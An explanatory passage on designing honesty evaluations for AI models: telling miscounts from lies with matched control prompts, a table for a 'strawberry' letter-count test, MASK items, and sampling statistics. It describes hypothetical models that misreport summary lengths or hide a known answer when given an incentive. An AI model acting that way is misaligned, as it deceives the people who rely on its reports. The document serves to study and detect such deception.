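Tokenization can plausibly explain only a few kinds of false statement, mainly those about letters, character positions and length. It can't explain a false claim to have run a program or verified an equation. Even where it is a plausible explanation, the pattern of errors can help distinguish a mistake from a lie. Suppose an agent reports that its summaries are under a 500-word limit when they average 700 words. If it also estimates them at about 480 words when no limit is set, it is probably bad at judging length. If it estimates them at 700 without a limit, the limit has changed its answer. That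 doesn't prove it lied, since the number 500 in the prompt may have lowered its estimate. The evaluator could check this by mentioning 500 in a context unrelated to the summary.

How much doubt evaluators should accept when labeling a statement a lie depends on what the label is for. Evaluators who use a benchmark to compare models should leave out items they can't classify, because labeling mistakes as lies distorts the ranking. A developer who monitors an agent with access to important systems should investigate an ambiguous case, since a harmless explanation may be wrong and the agent may repeat the behavior.

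### Controls for an honesty test

A letter-counting test can distinguish a miscount from a lie by changing one part of the prompt at a time. The table shows the results to expect from a model that often miscounts the letters in "strawberry" and from a model that knows the count but will hide it if given a reason.

| Prompt | Model that miscounts | Model that hides the count |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, with a one-digit answer | Often "two" | "Three" |
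| The same role and format as the pressure prompt, but no incentive | Often "two" | "Three" |
| An incentive to say "two" | "Two" about as often as before | "Two" much more often |
| An incentive to say "four" | "Four" no more often than before | "Four" much more often |
| A tool result that states three, and an incentive to say "two" | "Three" | "Two" |

The first row tests whether the model can perceive the fact. It has to use the same answer format as the pressure prompt, so that reasoning can't help in only one condition. The second row is the matched item without pressure. Comparing it with the third row shows the effect of the incentive, and the fourth row controls for a model's tendency to answer "two". In the last row, the count no longer depends on spelling, so a miscount can't explain a wrong answer, though the model might still overlook the tool result or treat the scene as fiction.

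The same approach would close the gap in MASK's items that supply facts. The evaluator can give a fresh copy of the model the same facts, without the incentive to lie, and ask it to state them. If it can't, the model's false answer under pressure is weak evidence of dishonesty. The evaluator should publish the number of items on which the model fails this check instead of silently dropping them, because a model that fails often may be hiding what it can read.

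Repeating each prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance. If a model says "two" in 20% of its neutral answers, it will say so about 4 times in 20 attempts. Eight or more would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and 15 or more less than once in a million. A count of 15 under pressure would show that the incentive affects the answer, but not which of the 15 answers were lies, since some would have been "two" anyway.

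Repeating the same question doesn't distinguish a belief from a fixed habit. A model that always answers "1" will give three identical neutral answers and appear to have a firm belief. The evaluator should also change the word, the order of the options and the form of the question, for example by asking whether "strawberry" has more r's than "cherry". Using the information in another task is a better sign of belief. For example, the model with the secret about the user's gender chose feminine forms in French. For a letter count, the evaluator could ask for a list of words with exactly three r's and check whether "strawberry" is on it.
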